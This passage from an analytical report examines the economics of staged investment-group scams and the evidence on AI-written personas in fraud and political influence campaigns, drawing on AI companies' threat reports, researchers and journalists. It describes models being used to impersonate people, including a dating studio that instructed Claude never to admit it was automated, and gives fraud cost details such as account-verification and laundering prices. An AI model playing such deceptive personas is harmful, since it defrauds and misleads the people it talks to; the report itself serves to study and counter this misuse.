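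Even so, staged groups benefit less from cheap conversation than simpler frauds do. The marketplace seller in Squire's experiment needs no cast or investment platform, so a payment of $35 or $70 is far more than the cost of the chat. The staged group in the example still spends $87.50 on each target. Even if every target paid, the group would need to take an average of $125 from each to break even, because it loses 30 percent to laundering.

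### Phone numbers and accounts

Each persona needs an account, and opening one on WhatsApp or Telegram requires a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Some companies keep thousands of SIM cards and sell verifications to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what these vendors charge. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram and $0.08 for Facebook. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the research, called such costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

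Ninety WhatsApp accounts cost about $92 at $1.02 each, which lowers the break-even rate with AI to 2.0 percent. But k is the cost of an account over its whole life, which includes more than verification. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many cheap virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If an operator had to pay for failed attempts at WhatsApp's average price, a 21 percent success rate would bring the cost to nearly $5 per working account, the figure used in the example. Platforms also ban accounts after they open. An operation that has to replace every account once pays $10 per persona, as in the third row of the second table.

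Location affects the price of a persona, since WhatsApp and Telegram show a member's phone number and an "Australian investor" with a foreign number looks odd. The average verification across all platforms cost $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Fraudsters evidently think a local number is worth the money, since the security company Group-IB found more than 20 WhatsApp accounts impersonating one Australian economist, all with Australian numbers.

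A profile that has to withstand closer inspection costs far more. Gressel and colleagues report prices of $70 to $100 for social media and dating profiles set up with somebody's identity documents. If all 90 personas needed an $85 profile, the break-even rate would be 12.8 percent with AI and 15.5 percent with people, so using AI would make little difference. An operation is more likely to buy such profiles only for the personas that targets examine. With $85 profiles for the professor and the assistant and $5 profiles for the rest, the break-even rate with AI is 2.7 percent.

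This suggests that measures against fake accounts become relatively more effective as conversation gets cheaper. Doubling k from $5 to $10 adds 12 percent to the cost of a target when people write the messages, but 26 percent when AI does. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms. The Cambridge index could show whether the ban raises prices there, but its published averages end in July 2025, too early to show much of the effect.

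Fraudsters can also spread the cost over more targets. According to Group-IB, a WhatsApp group holds up to 1,024 members. With 90 personas and 200 targets, the platform and accounts cost $3.25 per target instead of $32.50, but each additional target is another person who might dissent. Some suppliers seem to specialise in stockpiling accounts for others to use, such as the roughly 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that Meta removed in 2026.

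The fake platform costs little compared with any of this. A Chinese trafficking victim in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a copied investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. The victim heard this price from a team leader, but other evidence also suggests that platforms are cheap and reusable. Group-IB found that one fake crypto platform had the same contact details as 23 others and shared an internet address with 208 domains, many with similar designs. It traced more than $90,000 in deposits to that platform and estimated the whole network's revenue at $187 million by applying this sum to all 208 domains. But $90,000 times 208 is about $18.7 million, and sites that share an internet address may have different owners.

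### Reaching the targets

Once AI handles the conversation, recruiting becomes the largest cost in the example, at $50 of the $87.50. It is also the most uncertain cost, because operators' advertising bills rarely become public. Every extra $35 spent on recruiting a target raises the break-even rate by one percentage point. If recruiting actually cost $200, the break-even rate with AI would be 6.8 percent, higher than the rate when people handle the conversation and recruiting costs $50.

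Language models can write an advertisement, and other AI tools can fake the face in it, but someone still has to get it in front of people. The advertisements that Group-IB examined sometimes ran for only a few hours. They sent people with Australian internet addresses to a WhatsApp contact and everyone else to a legitimate website, which makes the fraud harder for foreign investigators to see. Operators who do this need a steady supply of advertising accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that charges between £5 and €300 for Google Ads accounts that already have a high level of trust. A $300 account adds $5 to the cost of each target if it brings in 60 before Google closes it, and $50 if it brings in six.

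### Moving the money

Scammers who persuade a target still need a way to receive the money. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, says that scammers now use AI at every stage of an operation but have not automated the whole chain. The company's investigators found that the main bottlenecks were setting up convincing businesses that can receive money, moving funds in ways that keep victims' trust, and laundering the proceeds. They also found limits on how fast operators could expand online, because platforms have long experience of detecting automated accounts. Meta has an interest in showing that platforms' defences work, but the bottlenecks it stresses are mostly in the financial system, and reports from courts and journalists also suggest this.

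A South African case shows why a fraud run from abroad may need local people. Morita Forestry, an investment scheme, collapsed in July 2026. In *The Story of a Money Mule*, Cedras (2026) interviewed a woman who had collected investors' deposits for it in her own bank accounts, converted them to cryptocurrency and sent them on, following instructions on WhatsApp. More than R3 million went through one of her five accounts in a single month. She had believed the job was genuine, and some investors have since threatened her and her family. A language model could have sent her the instructions, but the scheme still needed someone who could hold a South African bank account.

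American prosecutors describe a larger version of this. Bitdefender's *The money trail behind investment scams* cites an indictment alleging that two defendants managed more than a dozen people in New York who opened about 140 bank accounts in the names of around 45 shell companies. The accounts allegedly handled at least $43 million, or roughly $300,000 each. At that rate, an account costs little compared with what passes through it, but the operation must replace each account a bank closes.

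Many operations pay specialists to launder their money. *The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes "gateway companies" that connect scam operations with money launderers, and "motorcades", networks of people who specialise in moving cash. The NZ Herald reports that launderers who sell their services through the marketplace Huione Guarantee pay a deposit, which protects scammers from being robbed. The price depends on the crime and the place. Launderers charge more for money from frauds that victims are likely to report quickly, and they charge up to 60 percent to launder money in China.

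The 30 percent laundering cost in the worked example is therefore plausible but far from universal. If laundering takes 60 percent, the break-even rate with AI rises from 2.5 to 4.4 percent, which cancels about 70 percent of the saving from cheaper conversation. Other operations hardly pay for laundering at all. Group-IB saw fraudsters transfer stolen crypto straight to exchanges that check customers' identities, without trying to hide its origin. The Record cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that Chinese laundering networks handle about 10 percent of the money stolen in romance-baiting scams. If laundering cost nothing, the break-even rate with AI would be 1.75 percent.

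A shortage of bank accounts can also limit how much an operation earns, whatever each account costs. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated scammers whose targets included AI agents posing as victims. The scammers started with 50 mule accounts, bank accounts belonging to people like the woman in Cedras's story, and lost one each time an agent tricked them into revealing the account's details. Cheaper or faster conversation did not remove this limit. The result follows from the assumption that nobody replaces lost accounts. Real operations can recruit more mules, but only as fast as human recruitment and bank paperwork allow, however many targets their software can talk to.

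In the same simulation, scamming stopped being profitable when between 55 and 60 percent of apparent targets were decoys. But Satyam and colleagues assumed that each turn of conversation with a decoy cost the scammer a twentieth of a successful payment. At the prices Squire found, wasted conversation costs almost nothing, so decoys would hurt scammers mainly by exposing bank accounts.

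## What scam operations use language models for

No published case clearly shows a staged investment group in which software writes every fake member's messages and answers every target, although that would save the most labour. In the group with the best evidence of AI use, the fraudsters used a language model to translate.

### A group chat translated in one block

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraudsters, probably in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. Some messages invited people to join WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. One message reached an OpenAI investigator, who later received WhatsApp messages from the operation.

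A newcomer to one of these groups soon saw about half a dozen accounts talking about investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying levels of confidence and experience. Eventually the expert suggested that the newcomer invest too. According to OpenAI, the fraudsters produced the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

The model therefore translated a finished script. It did not control the members or decide what any of them would say to a particular target. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the Chinese text. A worker may have written it or copied it from an older fraud, and another model may have helped.

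Even so, this evidence is better than most, because OpenAI apparently had both the text that went through its model and the messages the operation sent to a target, while other accounts usually rest on only one of these.

Scripts are cheap and reusable anyway, so the main benefit of the translation is that fraudsters who write only Chinese can stage the conversation for Americans, and presumably for anyone else. Someone who writes all the lines together can also keep the members from contradicting one another, which would be harder if separate programs played them. Scripts don't cover everything, so after WhatsApp banned some of the groups, the fraudsters used the model to write messages that blamed the bans on false reports by a competitor.

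### Invented experts, lawyers and winners

Another operation, probably Cambodian, used ChatGPT more in its conversations with targets. OpenAI found that the fraudsters had it write detailed biographies for fake investment experts and employees of fake trading firms, and then social media messages in those characters' voices. They often pasted in messages that seemed to come from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as the character.

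These individual replies are the expensive part of the work, but a worker still had to copy each message into the model and send the answer. AI wrote messages for several characters in this case. OpenAI does not say whether more than one of them ever spoke to the same target, so the case does not show whether they worked together.

Earlier cases involved simpler uses. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a fake-job fraud with two main personas, a "recruiter" who advertised the work and a "mentor" who taught it. The scammers mostly used the model to translate short comments between Urdu and English. If a target seemed uneasy, the scammer claimed to have been defrauded before too, but said this job was safe. Many targets remained sceptical, and in some messages the mentor asked why they had stopped writing. OpenAI thinks few of them paid. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), from the same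 month, describes accounts that used the model to translate and generate short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English.

Two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used more elaborate personas. The fraudsters behind one of them, "False Witness", offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They invented at least six law firms and sometimes placed the same imaginary lawyer at several of them. They used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere, but they most often asked it for translations.

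The "Date Bait" scam came closer to automating social proof. It targeted Indonesian men with advertisements for a dating and escort service. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, human workers posing as receptionists used ChatGPT and automated software to continue the conversation and steer him to a dating platform. The platform showed profiles of supposedly available women beside a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to pay for his own missions.

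The happy clients in the feed served the same purpose as the members of an investment group who post their profits. They were much easier to produce, because targets could not ask them questions and the operation did not have to keep track of what each one had said. OpenAI does not report that the software played several clients in conversation with one target.

"Date Bait" probably took small sums from each victim. OpenAI estimates that it defrauded hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest that it made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this income. If it took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each lost about $500. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim who had already paid. That is about $1,200 at recent exchange rates, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000. A fraud that takes this little from each victim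 has more reason to automate its conversations than one that takes $200,000 from an investor.

### Thousands of personas on dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps with help from Anthropic's model, Claude. The studio used Claude to play many of the people on the apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of roughly 90 per person.

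Users, mainly American, swiped through profiles. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and the rest were real people whom the studio paid. Each message counted against a quota, and users bought more messages with in-app coins. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded "video" when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

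The paid workers made video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the app was authentic. They also answered messages by tapping one of three replies that a smaller model from another company suggested. The studio automated most of the conversation and hired people mainly to pass the checks that software would have failed.

The personas posed as rival matches and talked to each user separately rather than as a staged group. None of them had to vouch for an investment or agree with the others. Still, a feed full of interested strangers, likes and visitors probably made the app look popular. The case shows that software can sustain thousands of one-to-one conversations in a deceptive business. In a staged investment group, the personas would also have to respond to each other in front of the target and keep their stories consistent. That seems a modest technical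 step, but Anthropic did not observe anyone taking it.

### The 90 members of the OPCOPRO group

The evidence is weaker for the case that journalists most often cite as an AI-run group, a fraud that used the brand OPCOPRO. The security company Check Point published an investigation of the fraud in January 2026 and called it the "Truman Show" scam, after the film about a man who unknowingly lives on a television set.

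Targets received a text message that impersonated a well-known financial firm and promised returns above 70 percent, or saw an advertisement. They then joined a Hebrew-language WhatsApp group of about 90 members. Hackread's *New OPCOPRO Scam Uses AI and Fake WhatsApp Groups to Defraud Victim* names the two personas who led the group as Professor James and his assistant Lily. The two posted market commentary and tables of winning trades, and the members cheered. Some members also wrote to targets privately, answered their questions and described profits they claimed to have made.

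Outside the chat, the fraudsters registered five similar web domains between August and December 2025 and placed press releases on sites that publish them without checking. The releases announced a joint trading programme with major institutions, so a target who searched for the company would find what looked like news coverage.

After some weeks, the leaders offered access to an "institutional" trading app and promised returns of 370 to 700 percent within months. Targets could install it from Google Play or Apple's App Store. The app had no trading functions and only displayed pages from the fraudsters' server, where they could set any balance. It collected identity documents and gave instructions for depositing money. Google removed the Android version shortly before Check Point published its findings. The iPhone version was still available when the researchers checked, which Salmon (2026)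 also reported in *AI-driven 'Truman Show' trading scam hits app stores*.

Check Point has good evidence that the group was fake. Its evidence that software ran the members consists of signs that could have other causes:

| What Check Point observed | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Unreachable internet phone numbers, with caller names that do not match | Accounts bought in bulk, whoever writes the messages |
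| Profile pictures that look AI-generated | AI images on accounts that people operate |
| Messages with similar structure, timing and tone | One worker pasting from a script into several accounts |
| Stray Arabic or English words in Hebrew sentences | A human script that went through translation software |
| Formal messages without typos or slang | The same translation, or polishing with ChatGPT |
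| Instant replies | Saved answers or a simple auto-reply tool |
| Trades at prices the stock never reached | Ordinary lying |
| Generic websites and a bare app | A template from a supplier |

The stray words are the best sign that a language model was involved somewhere, but a block of translated Chinese, like the one OpenAI found, would explain them at least as well as 90 autonomous members would.

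Fraudsters also had ways to simulate a crowd without language models. Group-IB describes "promoters" in investment scams who bring extra personas into a chat and switch between the roles of successful participant, adviser and observer. Many scam sites share "chat simulators", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Investment Scams Spread Across Asia With International Reach*. Software that plays back prepared messages from several accounts would produce much of the uniformity that Check Point noticed.

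Check Point's remaining argument is that human workers would find it difficult to maintain such consistent personas and continuous activity. But DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker, said he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles on a typical shift. If a worker can manage 30 profiles, three workers could run the 90 accounts in the OPCOPRO group, most of which only had to post praise, so the group's size is not evidence of automation. At that rate, the 4,700 personas on the dating apps would have needed more than 150 workers, which is some evidence of automation even without Anthropic's records.

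The private chats would be more revealing, because a person or a bot had to answer each target's own questions. Check Point attributes these messages to bots but lists no separate signs of automation in them.

### How an inference became a fact

Check Point words its central claim cautiously, writing "we assess" that the attackers used automation, including language models, to produce personas, conversations and continuous activity. But elsewhere in the article it calls the group a "fully controlled AI generated environment" and says that AI removes the need for a large workforce "entirely". The article also promotes Check Point's mobile security product, which gives the company a reason to stress how new the threat is.

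Press reports mostly repeated the stronger version. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* described the 90 members and the private messengers as AI-generated. Hackread wrote that most of the members were "just automated bots". In a Philadelphia television report, *"Truman Show Scam" bilking unsuspecting victims out of money*, Han (2026) said that the moderator and all participants were AI agents, and quoted Dave Meister of Check Point: "There's no real people in there." A machine-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* (2026), also presents the AI-made personas and communities as established fact.

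The published evidence supports only the claims that the members used false identities, that someone controlled them centrally, and that the fraudsters probably used AI for pictures and at least some of the text. It does not establish whether people or software operated the accounts. Five articles that all rely on Check Point's article are no stronger evidence than that article alone.

An investigator can hardly tell from a chat transcript whether a worker pasted in a model's reply or a program posted it, because the target sees the same words either way. To find out, the investigator would need the AI company's account records, the scam operation's software, or someone who worked for the operation.

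### What workers describe

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam compounds about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Thirty said workers reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

Workers used ChatGPT for three routine tasks. They had it rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They had it translate messages into languages including Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. They also pasted in a chat history, or just the target's last few messages, and asked for a reply. In each case a person moved text by hand between ChatGPT and the chat with the target.

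More ambitious uses were less common, reported by fewer than 35 percent of the 34 insiders. Some operations used models to vary their opening messages, so that a thousand "wrong number" texts would not all read alike. Some managers circulated collections of prompts that had worked well. A few operations were testing parallel chats, in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage.

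Interviewees across the larger group of 145 insiders emphasised that senior staff kept control of extraction. This stage is short and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so managers gave it to their most skilled people. They also had to coordinate the conversation with the fake platform and the laundering. An operation could save a lot of labour by automating everything before this stage and still have a person request the large payment.

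Gressel and colleagues found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample is not random. Models have also become much cheaper and more capable since the interviews. But people from inside the industry described the same mixture of translation, polishing and drafting that OpenAI found in its records. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound on the border of Myanmar and Thailand, also said he saw criminal groups use AI.

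### Software for managing many accounts

Copying and pasting is clumsy, and several companies sold software that reduced it. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. He worked with the Associated Press (AP) on behalf of C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security threats.

One product, KT Smart Translation, let a worker log in to accounts on 14 platforms and chat in more than 100 languages through four translation services, including ChatGPT. It could also translate the chats into Chinese for supervisors. A separate chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, stored information a worker gave it about a profession and helped the worker answer in character, so a worker who knew nothing about engineering could play an engineer.

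The other set came from a company called 007TG. Its tool SCRM Champion put conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, suggested follow-ups and could generate automatic replies. Workers could check whether a colleague had already spoken to a target and pass the target on. Another tool, WorkGram, let one user control several Telegram accounts and post to many groups with one click. A single worker could use these functions to play most of the members of a staged group.

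Language models also make the distinction between human-run and automated personas less clear. A worker might write one message, accept a suggestion for the next and leave the third to an automatic reply. Whether it is accurate to say that "AI ran the members" then depends on how often the worker intervened, which outsiders cannot see.

Di Girolamo could show what the tools were able to do, but often not how scammers used them. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so he could confirm that it connected to OpenAI's models but not which ones it used. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers. The analysis company TRM Labs estimated that scammers who bought these AI tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to AP findings published in the Altoona Mirror (2026). That figure is the buyers' total earnings, and how much they would have earned without AI is unknown.

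### Old routines with new tools

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably operated in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city with many reported scam compounds. Its members ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation frauds at the same time. They used ChatGPT to create dating profiles and fictitious investment experts, to write and translate messages, and to forge passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned individuals who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

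The network also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs for "chatters" in Poipet, with flights, meals and accommodation included. It would have had little reason to recruit people to chat if software were handling its conversations. Other users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

Several other operations still depended on human labour and used AI to manage their workers. In 2025, OpenAI found that a scam centre in Myanmar had asked ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. The managers of "Date Bait" used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports with estimates of how much each target could still pay. Di Girolamo found that 007TG's monitoring tool, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of workers' desktops and could connect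 to more than 20 families of models.

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most of the scam activity it had stopped added AI to existing methods. The dating apps are the clearest exception, because the studio designed the business around AI personas. The two most automated cases, the dating apps and "Date Bait", both appear to have earned modest sums from many people. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with what the break-even model predicts.

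### What these sources would miss

AI companies see only their own users, and often only part of what those users do. When a worker asks ChatGPT to translate one message, OpenAI cannot tell from that request how many other personas are in the same chat. OpenAI notes that an operation may use different models at different stages of its work. The dating studio did this, and Anthropic could describe the studio's whole system only because so much of the activity went through Claude.

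Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Its 2026 report contains just one detailed fraud case. This selection makes scammers' use of AI look more advanced than it usually is.

Open-weight models create the opposite bias. An operator who wants software to run 90 members has good reason to choose a model that no company monitors, and in Squire's experiment several open-weight models persuaded simulated buyers to pay at very low cost. If such groups exist, they may never appear in a report by OpenAI or Anthropic. The instruction to avoid Chinese models reduces this bias for the compounds in Gressel and colleagues' interviews, but CloudSeven already supported DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models alongside American ones.

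Interviews don't depend on company records. The AP spoke to 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. However, researchers can most easily find former workers from operations that employed many people, and a small team that uses software instead of trafficked labour leaves few to interview.

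Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* examines four channels linked to West African fraud networks, which carried 6,629 posts in 2026. Users of these channels, like scammers in the compounds, discussed generative AI, face-swapping and voice cloning, and some channel leaders sold "VIP classes" and packages of AI tools. People who sell classes have an incentive to exaggerate what the tools can do. Someone who could run a convincing set of fake personas from a laptop would have less reason to advertise the method, and might well not appear in any of these sources.

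## AI persona networks in political influence campaigns

Networks of AI-written personas are much better documented in politics than in fraud because political operators post in public. An investigator can search for a model's output online and count the likes, whereas only members can read a fraudster's group chat. Since 2017, Meta has published reports on what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together under false identities to mislead people about who is speaking. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish similar reports on users they ban.

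### A model that decided which persona acted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the influence campaign most like an automated cast of personas, a commercial service from early 2025 that sold political influence to clients in several countries. Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leanings. Claude wrote the personas' comments in the appropriate languages and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. Anthropic considered these decisions the most novel part of the operation.

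According to The Hacker News (2025), the operator kept a structured record of each persona's attributes and past activity, which helped keep the persona consistent across platforms. The accounts had instructions to reply with humour or sarcasm if other users accused them of being bots. Anthropic's researchers identified at least four campaigns that used this system. Among other things, the personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supported politicians in Kenya.

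In the scam operations described so far, workers mostly decided which persona should speak. The influence service is good evidence that a model could already make many of these choices for about a hundred personas in early 2025.

Its effect on the public is less clear. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, probably a few hundred per persona, but the total seems to count the people they approached. Anthropic does not say how many replied or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, but this is weak evidence that the service failed, because the operator was apparently trying to promote moderate views through long-term contact rather than go viral.

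### Crowds that replied to themselves

Other operators generated comments in batches to fake discussions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, probably from China, that the company named "Sneer Review". Typically, a "main" account posted a comment on TikTok or X and other accounts replied to it. Some comments praised the closure of the American aid agency USAID, and others criticised it. The network generated 220 comments for one TikTok video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of the discussion was probably fake.

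The network's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from its main account usually got about 10,000 views. OpenAI warns that much of this engagement may have been fake too.

OpenAI linked another network, "High Five", to a marketing company in the Philippines. The network ran five TikTok channels that promoted President Marcos, and dozens of otherwise empty accounts posted supportive comments under the videos. It posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, but OpenAI found none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The channels had 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and their videos received anywhere from under 100 to more than a million views. On Facebook, the operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets. They generated several hundred comments for one news story, which had about 23,000 comments in total.

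In February 2026, OpenAI described "Trolling Stone", a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Some users produced articles about the case, and others generated comments for fake accounts to post underneath. Under the instructions, each account was to post 20 times a day. The personas also commented on Rolling Stone Argentina's music posts to complain about coverage of Rudnev, and one reply to them expressed confusion. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement.

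In another case from the same report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets with different wording cannot prove this, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

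### More output, but usually little attention

OpenAI and Anthropic rate these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 covers activity on one platform with little sign that real people engaged with it. Category 2 covers activity on several platforms, also with little real engagement. A campaign reaches Category 3 if real people engage with it on several platforms, and Category 4 if its content reaches mainstream media. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

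The table gives the ratings for six other campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one of them, and three are among the nine that Anthropic described in September 2026.

| Campaign | Output | Attention observed | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncle Spam", from China | Comments for and against US tariffs | Few or no likes for most X posts | 2 | OpenAI |
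| STORM-2035, probably from Iran | Tweets in batches of about 12 | Typically 150 to 350 views and no likes | 1 | OpenAI |
| Fake Americans, probably from China | Comments and images about data centres and tariffs | Little or none for most posts | 1 | OpenAI |
| Fake local newsrooms, run from France | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, plus more than 250 commenting accounts | Little for most content | 2 | Anthropic |
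| Election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | No sign of reaching real people | 1 | Anthropic |

AI helps operators produce more content. Anthropic traced 70 newsrooms publishing in about 20 languages to one French advertising agency. Meta found some form of generative AI in every influence network it described in August 2026, and called this a meaningful shift from a year earlier. But most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement.

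Spending more on staff or personas did not reliably attract a larger audience. One ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement described operations with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run open-weight models. OpenAI searched for a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi that the user had described, and found YouTube videos with no more than four views each. Meta removed a Russian network that had invented a think tank and given its "analysts" AI-generated faces and videos. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, and its Facebook pages and Instagram accounts had about 200 followers each.

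These results may make AI personas look less effective than they are. AI companies sometimes stop a campaign before it can build an audience, as Anthropic did with the fake newsrooms. Operators who work for hire may also have little reason to persuade anyone, because they can make money if their clients are satisfied with the numbers on a dashboard. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views to give a target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

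### The campaigns that reached more people

Some networks had larger followings. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts run by an Israeli operation that probably worked for several clients. Its automated accounts posted relevant AI-written comments under posts from its main accounts, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. Less than half a percent of these followers could have been the network's own accounts, but Meta does not say how many of the others were real people. An Iranian network gained about 79,400 followers with only 31 Instagram accounts, some of which posed as American students and activists.

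The clearest exceptions relied on news outlets. Anthropic rated a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its content every day. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone" at the low end of Category 4 despite the poor response on Facebook, because regional Argentine news sites had published some of its articles.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation with an even higher rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed it in Category 5 and had never before disrupted an operation at that level. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, but they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*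 (2026) reports that much of the centre's published work came from local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. The high rating is therefore poor evidence for the power of AI personas.

The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An invented journalist can reach a newspaper's existing readers and doesn't have to attract an audience the way an invented commenter does.

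### Why a fraud can succeed without an audience

A staged group doesn't need a large audience to make money. The millions of dollars in crypto that the SEC traced in the Morocoin case came from 57 investors, the same as the number of views on the least popular of the Rybar tweets. In the earlier worked example, one person's payment is twice the cost of running an AI-run group. Such a group would stay in Category 1 no matter how much money it took from people, because all its activity happens in one chat.

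Personas also make up far more of what each target sees in a staged group than in a political influence campaign. The several hundred comments from "High Five" were at most a few percent of the discussion under the news story, whereas personas are 82 percent of the group's members in the worked example. Low engagement on social media is therefore very weak evidence about whether a staged group would persuade the people inside it.

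The companies' ratings are also of little use for judging private persuasion. Anthropic describes an operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, in which an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic rated the campaign Category 2 for the way it distributed material through its own media and social accounts, so the rating does not show whether the contacts believed the impostor. The contacts also already had a reason to trust the activist, whereas the members of an investment group start as strangers.

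The political evidence is more relevant to the contact stage of a fraud because, as in political campaigns, well-written text does not provide an audience. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were an important source of engagement for the "Date Bait" scam.

Fraudsters already use some of the same methods as political operators. In a job scam that OpenAI described in June 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to write a whole conversation among several personas about their earnings. But deceiving someone for weeks is harder than posting fake comments. Accounts in "Sneer Review" had names that did not match their languages, and a STORM-2035 account that usually wrote about Scotland in English once posted in Spanish. Someone scrolling past might not notice such mistakes, but a fraud target who sees the same personas every day for four months has many more chances to catch them. Sarcasm that may drive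 away a stranger who suspects a bot is also unlikely to satisfy an investor asking why a withdrawal has not arrived.

A little evidence suggests that approaching people privately is difficult even with AI. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a probable Chinese operation whose personas posed as journalists and consultants to obtain information. Its users translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews but seem to have had limited success in getting replies. Fraudsters may do better because they quickly learn which messages bring in money and can drop the rest, and the AI personas on the dating apps did keep thousands of people talking.

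An influence firm can charge its client, but a staged group also has to persuade each target to pay and then get the money past banks or crypto exchanges. Political persona networks provide almost no evidence about how well AI would handle either task.

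## Experiments on whether AI personas win more trust

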